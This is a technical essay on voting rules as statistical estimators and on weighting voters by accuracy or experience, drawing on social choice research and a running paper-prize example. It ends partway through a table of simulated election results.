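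Borda scores appear as soon as r is close to one. Write r = 1 + ε, with ε small. Then r^S is approximately 1 + εS, so the sum for x depends only on the average number of agreements among the rankings that put x first. Every one of these rankings agrees with all the pairwise comparisons that x wins, and the number of those is x's Borda score. Any other pair of alternatives stands in one order in half of these rankings and in the opposite order in the other half, so it contributes n/2 agreements on average, where n is the number of voters. This contribution is the same whichever alternative x is. Therefore

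average S(R) over rankings with x first = Borda score of x + a constant.

In the example, A has a Borda score of 101 and an average of 141.5, and B has a Borda score of 109 and an average of 149.5. The constant difference is 40.5, half the number of voters.

How close to chance the voters must be for Borda to do better depends on how many of them there are. If ten times as many people vote in the same proportions, every exponent is ten times as large, and A overtakes B at p ≈ 0.5015 instead of 0.515. So Borda does better only when all the ballots together contain little evidence. Its advantage in this example is also small, since B's probability is never as much as four percentage points above A's. Condorcet was wrong in principle, but a panel of even moderately competent reviewers would lose nothing by following his rule in this case.

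Elkind and Shah write in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that Young's calculation is flawed because he seems to have included cycles among the possible truths, although he meant to consider only rankings. This makes no difference with three alternatives, because a cycle below the best alternative would need three others. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) corrected and extended the analysis in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, and the finding about Borda still holds. According to Elkind and Shah's restatement, the alternative most likely to be best is always a Borda winner when the noise is high enough, and is always at the top of a Kemeny ranking when the noise is low enough.

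### Choosing a rule by choosing a noise model

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm start with a familiar rule and look for a noise model under which that rule returns the maximum likelihood estimate. Under the model, the votes must be independent and follow the same distribution once the truth is fixed.

Every *scoring rule*, which gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, picks the alternative most likely to be best under some model of how people vote. Suppose the truth specifies only the best alternative, w, and the probability of each vote is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the vote gives to w. Multiplying over all voters gives a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of w's total score, so the most likely w is the alternative with the highest score. With three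 alternatives, the models for three scoring rules give the best alternative the following chances of each position. *Veto* is the rule that gives a point for every position except the last.

| Rule | Points | Best comes first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Veto | 1, 1, 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Plurality is thus the right rule for reviewers who, when they fail to recognise the best paper, are as likely to put it last as second. This is why A's 25 last places in the sixty-voter profile don't count against it. I find it hard to imagine such reviewers, since someone who slightly underrates the best paper should be more likely to put it second than last. Borda's model is more plausible because it makes the best alternative less likely to appear in each lower position on the ballot.

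Any number greater than one could replace the 2 in the construction. With 1.5, Borda's model gives the best alternative a 47 per cent chance of coming first, 32 per cent of coming second and 21 per cent of coming last, the same as in the Mallows model at p = 0.6. The two models differ only in how they order the remaining alternatives. Borda's model orders them at random, while the Mallows model's order tends towards the true one. Borda is the rule to use if the panel thinks that one paper stands out and the rest are equally good. If it thinks the papers have a complete order of merit, the Mallows calculation applies.

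Many other rules have no such model. If s is the maximum likelihood estimate for each of two groups of voters, it also maximises the product of the two likelihoods, so it must be the estimate for the groups combined. This is Young's reinforcement condition again, and a single violation shows that a rule has no such model. Conitzer and Sandholm give one for the *single transferable vote*, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices. In one group, three voters rank C>A>B, four A>B>C and six B>A>C. C is eliminated, its three ballots go to A, and A beats B by seven to six. A second group votes the same way with B and C exchanged, so A wins there too. In the combined vote, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first.

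*Copeland's rule*, which ranks alternatives by the number of pairwise contests they win minus the number they lose, also fails. The size of each majority doesn't affect the score, so an alternative can narrowly win several contests in each group, then lose some of them when the groups are combined because the other group's opposing majorities are larger. Copeland's rule fails the test whether the truth to be found is a single best alternative or a whole ranking, while the single transferable vote passes in the second case.

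Without the requirement of independence, every rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, because one can write down a model that gives probability zero to every profile on which the rule would be wrong. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that the models they allow may still be unreasonable, and they present this as a benefit of the method. Someone who prefers a rule can look at the errors in the model behind it, decide whether real voters make them, and change the model if they do not, which may lead to a better rule.

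However, passing the test is only a weak reason to choose a rule. Plurality passes and Copeland's rule fails, but when votes follow the Mallows model, Copeland's rule can recover the true ranking from far fewer votes than plurality needs.

### The number of votes and the cost of counting them

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, calculated how many votes from the Mallows model a rule needs to return the true ranking with probability at least 1 − δ. No rule needs fewer than Kemeny with random tie-breaking. Kemeny is the maximum likelihood estimator for the Mallows model, but they give another noise model in which the maximum likelihood estimator needs more votes than some other rule.

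For fixed p, the required number grows as follows with the number of alternatives, m.

| Rule | Votes needed for the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland | in proportion to ln(m/δ) |
| Borda | at most in proportion to m² ln(m/δ) |
| Plurality | at least in proportion to (p/(1 − p))^m |

Kemeny and Copeland do well because both return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking. The chance that a majority gets a given pair wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, while the number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of alternatives, so doubling the alternatives adds only a fixed number of votes to the total needed. Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that no rule can improve on this rate of growth. The figure for Borda is an upper limit, so it may need fewer votes.

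Plurality is poor at ordering the worst alternatives. With twenty alternatives and p = 0.6, only about one ballot in 2,700 ranks either of the two worst first. A thousand voters would probably give neither of them a first place, leaving plurality no basis for ordering them. This matters less to a panel that wants only a winner, since the best alternative still receives about a third of the first places and the second best about two ninths. Caragiannis and colleagues mention an earlier study by Chierichetti and Kleinberg of voting with a single correct answer, in which plurality was close to optimal.

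A voting rule can find the true ranking even if voters do not submit full rankings. In an approval vote, each voter names a set of acceptable alternatives without ordering them. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* reports that if each voter approves a random number of alternatives, the number of votes needed to find the true ranking grows only polynomially with m, the number of alternatives. Because the cut-off varies, the votes separate alternatives in the middle of the order as well as those near the top.

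The drawback of the Kemeny rule is that it is hard to compute. Three alternatives have six possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have more than two billion billion. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, and because the problem is *NP-hard*, there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah proved that finding the alternative most likely to be best under the Mallows model is also NP-hard.

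Young thought in 1994 that modern computers had largely removed the difficulty of computing the Kemeny ranking, and for a committee choosing among six options he was plainly right. Larger problems are often manageable too. When the pairwise majorities form a ranking, it is the Kemeny ranking, so no search is needed. This usually happens with enough votes from the Mallows model. The hard cases are profiles with many cycles, where the votes are few or the model is wrong. Fast approximations exist for these cases. One that Elkind and Shah analyse, a rule of Nicolaus Tideman's, adds up the margins by which each alternative loses and elects the one with the smallest total. They proved that the best ranking with this winner on top has at most twice as many disagreements with the ballots as the Kemeny ranking. Copeland's rule is also quick to compute, and on Mallows votes the number of votes it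 needs grows no faster than the number Kemeny's rule needs.

### One error rate for everyone

These guarantees assume that all votes come from the model. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers what happens when a small fraction do not. It proves that if a method uses each voter's order of only a few alternatives, its error can grow with the square root of the total number of alternatives. Two different true rankings can produce almost the same votes on any small set, so corrupting a small fraction of votes can hide the difference. Complete ballots make it possible to avoid this growth, but only if the rule uses each ranking as a whole. Based on the proof, a rule that uses only the order of separate pairs seems to face the same limit.

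In all the models in this section, every voter's errors also follow the same probabilities, so voters may make different mistakes, but none is more likely than another to be right. Conitzer and Sandholm state this as a condition, and the Mallows model has a single p for all voters and all pairs. The ten reviewers who ranked the papers C>A>B without opening B do not meet this condition. Suppose that they judged A against C as well as anyone, but that their comparisons with B were coin tosses, which are equally probable whatever the truth and so should not count for any ranking. B>C>A keeps all 104 of its agreements, since none of the twenty coin tosses agreed with it, while A>B>C drops from 100 to 90. At p = 0.6, the votes are then 1.5¹⁴, or about 290, times as probable under B>C>A as under A>B>C. The calculation that treated all sixty reviewers alike gave a ratio of five.

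## How much more should an accurate voter count?

Most differences in accuracy are smaller than the one between a careful reviewer and a coin toss. If one reviewer picks the sounder of two papers nine times in ten and another does so six times in ten, both ballots are evidence, and a voting rule must specify how much more weight the first one gets.

Suppose that one of two alternatives is better, that each was equally likely to be the better one before the vote, and that voter i is right with a known probability pᵢ, independently of the others. If A is better, everyone who voted for A was right and everyone who voted for B was wrong. The probability of the ballots is then the product of pᵢ for A's voters and 1 − pᵢ for B's voters. If B is better, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A after the vote are the first probability divided by the second:

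odds that A is better = ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's voters ÷ ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's voters.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is more probable than B exactly when A's voters have the larger total of

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

which is the *log-odds weight* of voter i. No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable alternative for every possible set of ballots. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, derived the rule. Nitzan and Paroush had in mind people who share an aim but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments.

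A voter with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of zero. If there was reason to favour A before the vote, the logarithm of the prior odds for A is added to A's total. Odds of three to one add 1.10, as much as a vote for A from someone with accuracy 0.75.

### One expert and four others

Suppose one voter, the expert, has accuracy 0.9 and four others have accuracy 0.6. The expert's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and the others have ln 1.5 = 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the expert always decides. The group is right 90 per cent of the time, against 78.6 per cent under simple majority. The other four votes still affect how confident we should be in the result. The expert's answer has a 98 per cent chance of being right if all four agree with it, and 64 per cent if all four disagree.

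More accurate colleagues can overrule her:

| Accuracy of the other four | Expert's weight relative to each of theirs | Who can overrule the expert | Simple majority is right | Log-odds rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.4 times | nobody | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | all four together | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | any three | 95.7% | 95.7% |

When the ordinary voters each have an accuracy of 0.7, the weighted vote does better than either the expert alone or a simple majority. At 0.8, the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority. The rule changes at about 0.63, above which four ordinary votes outweigh the expert's, and again at 0.75, above which three ordinary votes outweigh those of the expert and the fourth voter combined. Nitzan and Paroush set out the general conditions under which the best rule is simple majority, following one expert or something in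 between in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984).

The weights therefore don't have to be exact. In a group like this, a ratio above 4 makes the expert a dictator, a ratio between 2 and 4 lets the other four overrule her only if they all agree, and a ratio below 2 gives simple majority rule. An error in estimating someone's accuracy does no harm unless it moves the ratio across one of these limits.

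Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, bound a group's chance of error under the log-odds rule using Φ, the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over all voters. They prove that the chance of error is at most e^(−Φ/2), and that it can be small only if Φ is large. A voter with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88 to Φ and one with accuracy 0.6 adds 0.04, so the expert contributes about 22 times as much, although her weight is only 5.4 times as large. The bound is loose for small groups. For the expert and four voters with accuracy 0.6, it gives a maximum chance of error of 59 per cent, but the actual chance is 10 per cent.

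### Estimating accuracy from past answers

These accuracies are usually unknown. If a voter has answered m earlier questions and got k of them right, the obvious estimate of her accuracy is k/m, which gives her a weight of ln(k/(m − k)). But this gives infinite weight to a voter who has answered just three questions, all correctly. Berend and Kontorovich study two alternatives.

One option is to use k/m − ½ as the weight, which never exceeds one half. This is safe with very short records but undervalues outstanding voters. Even if the records matched the true accuracies of 0.9 for the expert and 0.6 for each of the other four voters, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.1, and the expert would only tie with the other four when they all opposed her.

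The other alternative is to start from a guess about how accuracy varies among voters. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), which is the same as adding one right and one wrong answer to each voter's record. Three correct answers out of three now give a weight of 1.39, and thirty out of thirty give 3.43.

Berend and Kontorovich tested the methods on simulated groups of five voters. When they drew the accuracies at random from the whole range, the third formula did best however many past answers each voter had, as expected when its starting guess is true. The first formula needed about sixty past answers per voter to overtake k/m − ½. In another test, with accuracies chosen to make k/m − ½ perform badly, the first formula did best of the three from about thirteen past answers per voter onwards.

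A guarantee requires far more data. Berend and Kontorovich give a check that the organisers can make from the records alone. They prove that the chance that a group passes the check but still gets the answer wrong is at most the sum of 1/√m over the voters, where m is the number of past answers recorded for each voter. For five voters, lowering this limit to 5 per cent takes 10,000 past answers each. The group of one expert and four voters with accuracy 0.6 would be too weak to pass at any useful level, even with perfect records.

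The auxiliary information here is a record of each voter's past answers, which someone has to mark right or wrong. The organisers of the paper prize would need to find papers that each reviewer had previously judged and learn which results had held up. Few reviewers have even thirteen such cases on record, and the earlier papers would have to resemble the new ones.

### Knowing only who is more accurate

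It is often easier to rank voters by accuracy than to measure how accurate they are. *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the ranking is known and that no voter is less accurate than a coin toss. Its main rule counts the ballots in order, starting with the most accurate voter, and picks the answer that achieves the largest lead at any point in the count. If the ballots in order are A, A, B, B, B, then A leads by two after the second ballot and B never leads by more than one, so A wins despite having fewer votes.

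The rule guards against the worst case. For each answer, Halpern and colleagues ask how much more probable the ballots could be if the other answer were true, given any accuracies that fit the order. They prove that this ratio is greatest when some number of voters at the top of the list are almost perfect and everyone below them guesses at random, so only the lead among those top voters matters.

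Knowing only the order of the voters' accuracies is less useful when one voter is far better than the rest. In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the rule is right 81.5 per cent of the time if a coin toss settles ties. Simple majority is right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the expert alone is right 90 per cent of the time. When the voters are more alike, knowing the order is nearly as good as knowing the accuracies. Halpern and colleagues simulated ten voters with accuracies between 0.5 and 0.7, and their rule was right 76.1 per cent of the time, against 76.7 per cent for the log-odds rule with known accuracies.

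They also used polls from the 2016 American presidential election, ordered by date on the assumption that later polls are more accurate. For each state and candidate, they recorded whether each poll was above or below the polling average and predicted which side of that average the actual vote would fall on. The table compares their rule with a majority vote of the polls, with ties broken against the oldest poll.

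| Candidate | Largest lead, all polls | Majority, all polls | Largest lead, polls since 1 October | Majority, polls since 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 83.3% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Johnson | 68.4% | 51.0% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Trump | 90.2% | 82.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

The order helps a great deal when old polls are included but hardly at all when they are removed. Most of its value in these data seems to come from giving old polls less weight, which anyone could do without the order by discarding them.

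In another test, Halpern and colleagues used other people's opinions to predict whether a person liked a kind of sushi. They ranked those other people by how often each had agreed with that person before. Their rule was right 65 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on what counted as liking, and three standard recommendation methods were right 50 to 67 per cent of the time. On artificial data, the best of those methods did better than the rule. In one case, it was right 87 per cent of the time and the rule 76.5 per cent.

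A poll's date or sample size is easy to obtain as auxiliary information, since the pollster publishes it and nobody has to grade any answers. But it is useful for weighting only if it correlates with accuracy.

### Letting voters judge one another

When there are no marked answers, the votes themselves can be used to estimate each voter's accuracy. One old proposal treats the majority's answer as correct and gives more weight to voters who often agree with it. This can give an expert too little weight to affect the result. In the first example, she would agree with the majority 79 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, because each voter's own ballot helps to form the majority. Her weight would then be 1.6 times that of each other voter. It would have to exceed 2 times to change any outcome, so the rule is still simple majority and further rounds of reweighting change nothing.

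Grofman and Feld suggested in 1983 that voters rate one another, with each rating counting in proportion to the rater's own weight. Google's PageRank counted links to web pages in a similar way. Their method depends on people being able to recognise ability in others.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, studied how well a judge has to know the subject in order to weight the voters. Their judge never learns the right answers and estimates a voter's accuracy by how often the two of them agree. If the judge's own accuracy is q, she will agree with a voter of accuracy p with probability

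qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

This moves every estimate towards one half by the same proportion. A judge with accuracy 0.6 would estimate the accuracy of a 0.9 voter as 0.58 and that of a 0.6 voter as 0.52. The resulting weights are roughly proportional to p − ½, so a poor judge's weights are close to the cautious ones that Berend and Kontorovich use for short records.

These weights can work almost as well as the log-odds rule. In Abramowitz and Mattei's example, the five voters have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The group is right 82 per cent of the time with equal votes and 90 per cent with the log-odds rule. With weights from a judge whose accuracy is 0.6, the four less accurate voters can overrule the best one if they all agree, but the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time. The judge would need an accuracy above 0.962 to reproduce the log-odds rule exactly.

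Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that averaging the weights from several imperfect judges gives exactly the log-odds weights if the geometric mean of the judges' estimated odds equals the true odds. Judges who estimate accuracy by agreement cannot meet this condition because they all underestimate a good voter's accuracy, so averaging cannot cancel their errors.

### A test before the vote

Another way to measure accuracy is to give voters an exam. In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) proposed that the voters write it themselves. Each participant submits multiple-choice questions on the issue, and other participants rate them for relevance, clarity, bias, factual accuracy and difficulty. After the lowest-rated questions are removed, everyone answers a random selection that they neither wrote nor reviewed. Wrong answers lose marks so that guessing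 gains nothing on average. The score determines the person's weight for that decision only, either directly or through a capped version of the log-odds formula.

Manfredi proves that if accuracy varies, any bounded weight that rises with accuracy increases the average signal, where each vote counts as +1 if right and −1 if wrong. This doesn't guarantee better decisions. If the expert and her four colleagues received weights equal to their accuracies, the average signal would rise from 0.32 to 0.36. But the expert's weight would be only 1.5 times each colleague's, which is too little to overturn any simple majority, so the group would still be right 78.6 per cent of the time. Manfredi acknowledges that accuracy improves only if the average rises proportionally more than the spread.

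His numerical results are for 501 voters and a test of ten questions. The gains are largest when voters' average accuracy is close to one half and individual accuracy varies widely, and the log-odds version gains more than the direct one. He calculated these figures with a large-group approximation rather than a simulation of the whole procedure, and he reports no trial with people.

Ten questions are also too few to measure knowledge well. Someone who has a 60 per cent chance on each question gets at least eight right about one time in six, and someone with a 90 per cent chance gets eight or fewer about one time in four. With four options per question, the penalty for guessing reduces the score of a person who answers 60 per cent correctly to 0.47, and under the log-odds version a score below one half makes her vote count against the alternative she chose.

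The participants supply all the auxiliary information in this scheme, so they could manipulate it. A faction could write questions that only its own members can answer, or give low ratings to everyone else's questions. Manfredi leaves manipulation for later work, and his analysis assumes honest, independent votes.

### Learning the weights while a group of AI models works

A group that answers many questions can learn its members' accuracies as it goes. Liu and Etesami (2025) do this with groups of language models in *Online Mixture of Experts*. In each round, every model answers the same question, the group votes, and a scorer marks the answers. The marks update an estimate of each model's accuracy and a margin of error around it.

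Liu and Etesami give two methods. The first keeps equal votes but removes models from the group. When one model's accuracy is clearly below another's, the method calculates whether the weaker models still help the majority, and drops them if they don't. The second keeps all the models but gives them unequal votes. It searches for the weights that would make the group right most often if each model's accuracy were at the top of its margin of error. Liu and Etesami use a search because the log-odds formula is proven best only for questions with two possible answers. The search has to consider every combination of right and wrong models, which means 512 combinations for nine models and more than a million for twenty.

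Under their assumptions, the average cost of not knowing the best weights from the start shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. These are their results for groups of language models, over at most 10,000 rounds:

| Questions | Method | Models | Accuracy of the group | Accuracy of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Unequal votes | 9 | 92.7% | 60.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | Unequal votes | 5 | 73.5% | 69.4% |
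| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Removing models | 5, of which 3 are in the best group | 81.0% | 66.4% |

The comparison methods are general-purpose learning algorithms, which have to find good groups or weights without the voting formula. Log-odds weights calculated from the same marks would have been a harder comparison. Liu and Etesami also give each model a single accuracy for all the questions it receives, so a model good at algebra and poor at geometry gets the same weight for both.

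The auxiliary information is a mark for each model's answer after every round. In these experiments the marks came from the test sets' answer keys, but elsewhere a person could provide them. Someone who can mark answers immediately could often answer the question herself, so the method seems best suited to forecasts and other questions whose answers become known only after the decision.

Liu and Etesami say that their guarantees still hold if the models' errors are correlated, because the methods use only each model's own accuracy. But their formula for the group's accuracy multiplies the models' individual probabilities together, which is correct only if the models are independent. If they are correlated, the guarantee applies to the accuracy that the formula predicts, which can be very different from the group's real accuracy. For example, if four models with accuracy 0.7 always gave the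 same answer, their combined log-odds weight would overrule a model with accuracy 0.9, and the group would be right 70 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 91.7 per cent.

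## How can a rule use the experience behind each vote, and does it help?

Finding out how much each voter has seen is often easier than grading her past answers. Pitis and Zhang propose voting rules that use records of this experience. The rules allow a voter's experience to differ between alternatives, so a reviewer may know two of the papers well and the third hardly at all.

Their model comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in statistics and machine learning named after a row of slot machines that pay different amounts on average. A player can learn what a machine is worth only by playing it, and each payout is partly luck. In the voting model, every alternative has a true quality μ. Each time a voter observes the alternative, she sees a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Her *experience count* for an alternative is the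 number of times she has observed it. She averages her observations of each alternative and votes according to the averages. The rule receives the votes and the experience counts, but not the observations.

For the prize panel, suppose that each reviewer picks claims at random from a paper, checks them and gives each one a mark. If the marks vary around the paper's true soundness with variance σ², an average of c marks has variance σ²/c, so a reviewer who checks four times as many claims halves her typical error. Pitis and Zhang also assume that no two voters share an observation, so the voters' errors are independent, and that the variances are known or can be treated as equal.

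The rule estimates the alternatives' qualities by finding the values that would make the votes most probable, then picks the alternative with the highest estimate. Pitis and Zhang point out that this differs from finding the alternative most likely to be best, which Young calculated for Mallows votes. They work through five cases that differ in what the voters report.

### When voters report numbers

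In Case 1, voters report their averages. Suppose one reviewer has checked 40 claims in a paper and reports an average mark of 7, and another has checked 10 and reports 5. The average of all 50 marks is (40 × 7 + 10 × 5)/50 = 6.6, which can be computed without the individual marks. The rule weights each report by its experience count, which is the same as weighting it by the inverse of its variance. Forecasters and medical statisticians have long combined estimates this way, and Pitis and Zhang do not claim it is new.

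Case 2 has two alternatives, A and B, and each voter reports only how much better one is than the other. The variance of that difference is the sum of the variances of her two averages, σ_A²/c_A + σ_B²/c_B. The best weight is again the inverse:

w = c_A c_B / (σ_B² c_A + σ_A² c_B).

A voter who wants the greatest weight should observe each alternative in proportion to its standard deviation, σ. If σ is 1 for A and 3 for B, forty observations split evenly give her estimate a variance of 0.5, while ten of A and thirty of B give 0.4. Pitis and Zhang conclude that she should observe both alternatives equally often, but that holds only if the variances are equal.

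### When voters report only a preference

In Case 3, there are still two alternatives, but each voter reports only which one she prefers. Let d be the quality of A minus the quality of B, and let sᵢ² be the variance of voter i's estimate of d, as in Case 2. She prefers A if her estimate is positive. The probability of this is G(d/sᵢ), where G(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The logarithm of the probability of all the votes is then

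L(d) = Σ ln G(d/sᵢ) over A's voters + Σ ln G(−d/sᵢ) over B's voters.

No simple formula gives the value of d that maximises this, but the panel doesn't need one. It needs to know only whether the most likely d is positive, which would make A the winner, or negative. Pitis and Zhang prove that L is concave, meaning that its slope keeps falling as d increases. Such a curve has one peak, or keeps rising in one direction if all the voters agree. If the slope is positive at d = 0, the peak must lie to the right of zero, and if it is negative, the peak must lie to the left. The slope at zero is easy to calculate:

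L′(0) = √(2/π) × (Σ 1/sᵢ over A's voters − Σ 1/sᵢ over B's voters).

A therefore wins exactly when its voters have the larger total of 1/sᵢ. With equal variances, this weight is proportional to

√(c_A c_B / (c_A + c_B)).

| Claims checked in A | Claims checked in B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The first three reviewers each made fifty checks, but the one who checked only one claim in A knows so little about A's quality that her preference counts for no more than that of a colleague who made four checks in all. However many more claims she checked in B, her weight could not exceed 1, the square root of her count for A. Three reviewers like her cannot outvote the one who divided her checks evenly between the papers (2.97 against 3.54), but four can (3.96). Their paper then wins, although the most likely difference in quality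 is only about 0.03σ.

The square root is there because a preference conveys a direction without an amount. It also connects the rule to the log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is best for a voter with known accuracy p. Here p = G(d/s). When d is small, the bell curve is almost flat over the relevant range, and

p ≈ ½ + d/(s√(2π)).

The log-odds weight of a voter close to chance is about 4(p − ½), so

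ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 4d/(s√(2π)) ≈ 1.6 d/s.

The value of d is unknown, but it multiplies every voter's weight by the same amount, so it doesn't affect who wins. We can drop it and use the weight from Case 3, 1/s. Counts of experience can therefore replace the record of marked answers that the log-odds rule normally requires.

The replacement is less exact when the difference in quality is large. The counts (25, 25) and (1, 49) give two reviewers weights in the ratio 3.57 to 1. The ratio of the reviewers' log-odds weights is 3.58 if the papers differ by 0.05σ, but 4.03 at 0.5σ and 5.15 at σ. If the organisers knew that the papers were σ apart, they should follow the well-prepared reviewer even against four lopsided ones, but at that distance such a split would arise less than once in a thousand votes. A voter with a smaller s is more often right whatever the difference in quality, so the counts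 still put the voters in the right order of accuracy, which is all that the rule of Halpern and colleagues needs.

Reducing an estimate to a preference loses information. Suppose the papers differ by 0.2σ and the panel can make a hundred checks in total. A single reviewer who makes fifty on each paper picks the better one 84 per cent of the time. If 25 reviewers make four checks each and then vote, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. If the 25 reported their averages instead, the rule could reach 84 per cent.

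How the reviewers divide the work also matters more when they report preferences. If one checks fifty claims in paper A and another checks fifty in paper B, neither can compare the papers, so both weights are zero. Under Case 1, their two averages would be as informative as if each had divided her checks evenly between the papers. Pitis and Zhang leave how to distribute experience within a group to later work, but their weights imply that reviewers on a panel that collects rankings should read overlapping sets of papers.

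### Full rankings

With more than two alternatives, a single accuracy figure cannot describe a voter, because she may be good at some comparisons and poor at others. Manfredi restricts his test-based weights to two alternatives for this reason. A voter has a separate experience count for each alternative, and in Case 4 Pitis and Zhang use these counts to weight every pairwise comparison in a full ranking.

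They couldn't find an exact solution, so they treat a voter's comparisons as if they were independent of one another. With three or more alternatives this is never true. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C is certain to rank A above C. All her comparisons with A also depend on the same average, so if a lucky run of observations makes A look too good, it does so against every rival at once. But the assumption turns the problem into many copies of Case 3. Taking the slope when all qualities are equal, as before, gives each alternative j a score that adds up over voters i and rival alternatives k:

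score of j = Σ ± √(cᵢⱼ cᵢₖ / (cᵢⱼ + cᵢₖ)),

with a plus sign if voter i ranks j above k and a minus sign if she ranks it below. (This is the version for equal variances.)

If every voter has observed every alternative equally often, all comparisons have the same weight. The score is then proportional to wins minus losses, which ranks the alternatives in the same order as the Borda count. Borda is also best for Mallows voters who are barely better than chance, for a similar reason, since both calculations start from the point at which votes contain no information. If some voters have more experience than others, but each has observed all the alternatives equally often, Case 4 becomes the Borda count with each ballot weighted by the square root of the voter's number of observations.

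The ten reviewers who ranked the papers C>A>B without opening B have a count of zero for B, so the rule gives weight only to their preference for C over A. If all the other counts are equal, B scores 38, A scores −14 and C scores −24, in units of one comparison, and B wins again.

Pitis and Zhang noticed that the false assumption can make the rule choose badly. Suppose a single voter ranks A>B>C and has observed A much less often than the other two. Her preference for B over C has a large weight because she knows both well. All of that weight goes to B's score, although the preference is no evidence that B is better than A. B can then beat A even though the only voter prefers A.

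They illustrate this with experience counts of 1, 10 and 10 and write that the rule will choose the second-best alternative. Working through the formula with equal variances gives a different result, in a calculation that is not in their paper:

| Counts for A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 10 | 1.91 | 1.28 | −3.19 | A |
| 1, 50, 50 | 1.98 | 4.01 | −5.99 | B |

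By the same arithmetic, the failure occurs once the two larger counts exceed 17. The published example would also demonstrate the failure if observations of A had more than 1.7 times the variance of the others. So the problem is real, but the paper's numbers don't produce it under the simplest assumption.

They fix this by dividing each alternative's score by the total weight of all comparisons involving it. The *normalised* score is 1 for an alternative that wins every comparison and −1 for one that loses every comparison. With counts of 1, 50 and 50, A now scores 1 and B scores 0.67, so A wins. However, an alternative that wins every comparison scores 1 whether voters have observed it once or fifty times. A little-known paper that happened to impress the few who opened it gets the same score as one that has held up under close reading.

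### Top choices and a learned rule

In Case 5, each voter names only her favourite. There is no convenient formula for the probability that a given alternative has a voter's highest average, so Pitis and Zhang offer three approximations.

- The *Monte Carlo* version estimates the slope at zero by averaging over random samples. It requires the actual variances, whereas the other two need only their ratios.
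- The *lower-bound* version scores the favourite's win over each rival as Case 4 would and ignores comparisons among the rivals.
- The *zero* version weights each vote by the square root of the voter's count for her favourite. A voter who has observed her favourite 36 times gets a weight of 6, and one who has observed it four times gets 2. This is the Case 3 weight for a voter who knows the rival's quality exactly.

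They also trained a neural network to choose winners from full rankings, which avoids the independence assumption. The network uses a design called Deep Sets. It takes the position and experience count of each alternative on a ballot and converts every ballot into a list of numbers in the same way. It adds up the lists for all voters and turns the total into a probability for each alternative. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, the result stays the same if two voters exchange both their ballots and their counts. The network, like the derived rules, can therefore favour experience but not a particular person.

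The network was trained on up to 5,000 batches of 128 simulated elections, each with 5 to 350 voters and 5 to 15 alternatives, to identify the alternative with the highest true quality. A new noise model requires only new simulations for the network, whereas the formulas have to be derived again.

### Results in simulated elections

Pitis and Zhang simulated 100,000 elections with ten alternatives for each number of voters from 3 to 300. They drew true qualities from a normal distribution with variance 1 and chose experience counts at random between 1 and 50. They measured *regret*, the true quality of the best alternative minus that of the winner. Picking a winner at random would give an average regret of about 1.54.

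In the main test, each observation has a variance of 1,000, so a voter who has observed two alternatives 25 times each ranks them correctly only 54 per cent of the time when their qualities differ by 1. These conditions suit rules derived for voters whose accuracy is close to chance.

The table gives the average regret. "Weighted Borda" multiplies each ballot by a simple function of the voter's counts, such as their mean or the square root of their mean. Pitis and Zhang report the best of several such functions. The benchmark is the Case 1 rule, which uses the voters' numerical averages as well as their counts.

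| Voters | Borda | Weighted Borda | Case 4 | Case 4, normalised | Learned rule | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2116 | 1.1863 | 1.1760 | 1.1879 | 1.1687 | 1.1642 |
| 10 | 0.9689 | 0.9493 | 0.9194 | 0.9231 | 0.9086 | 0.8625 |
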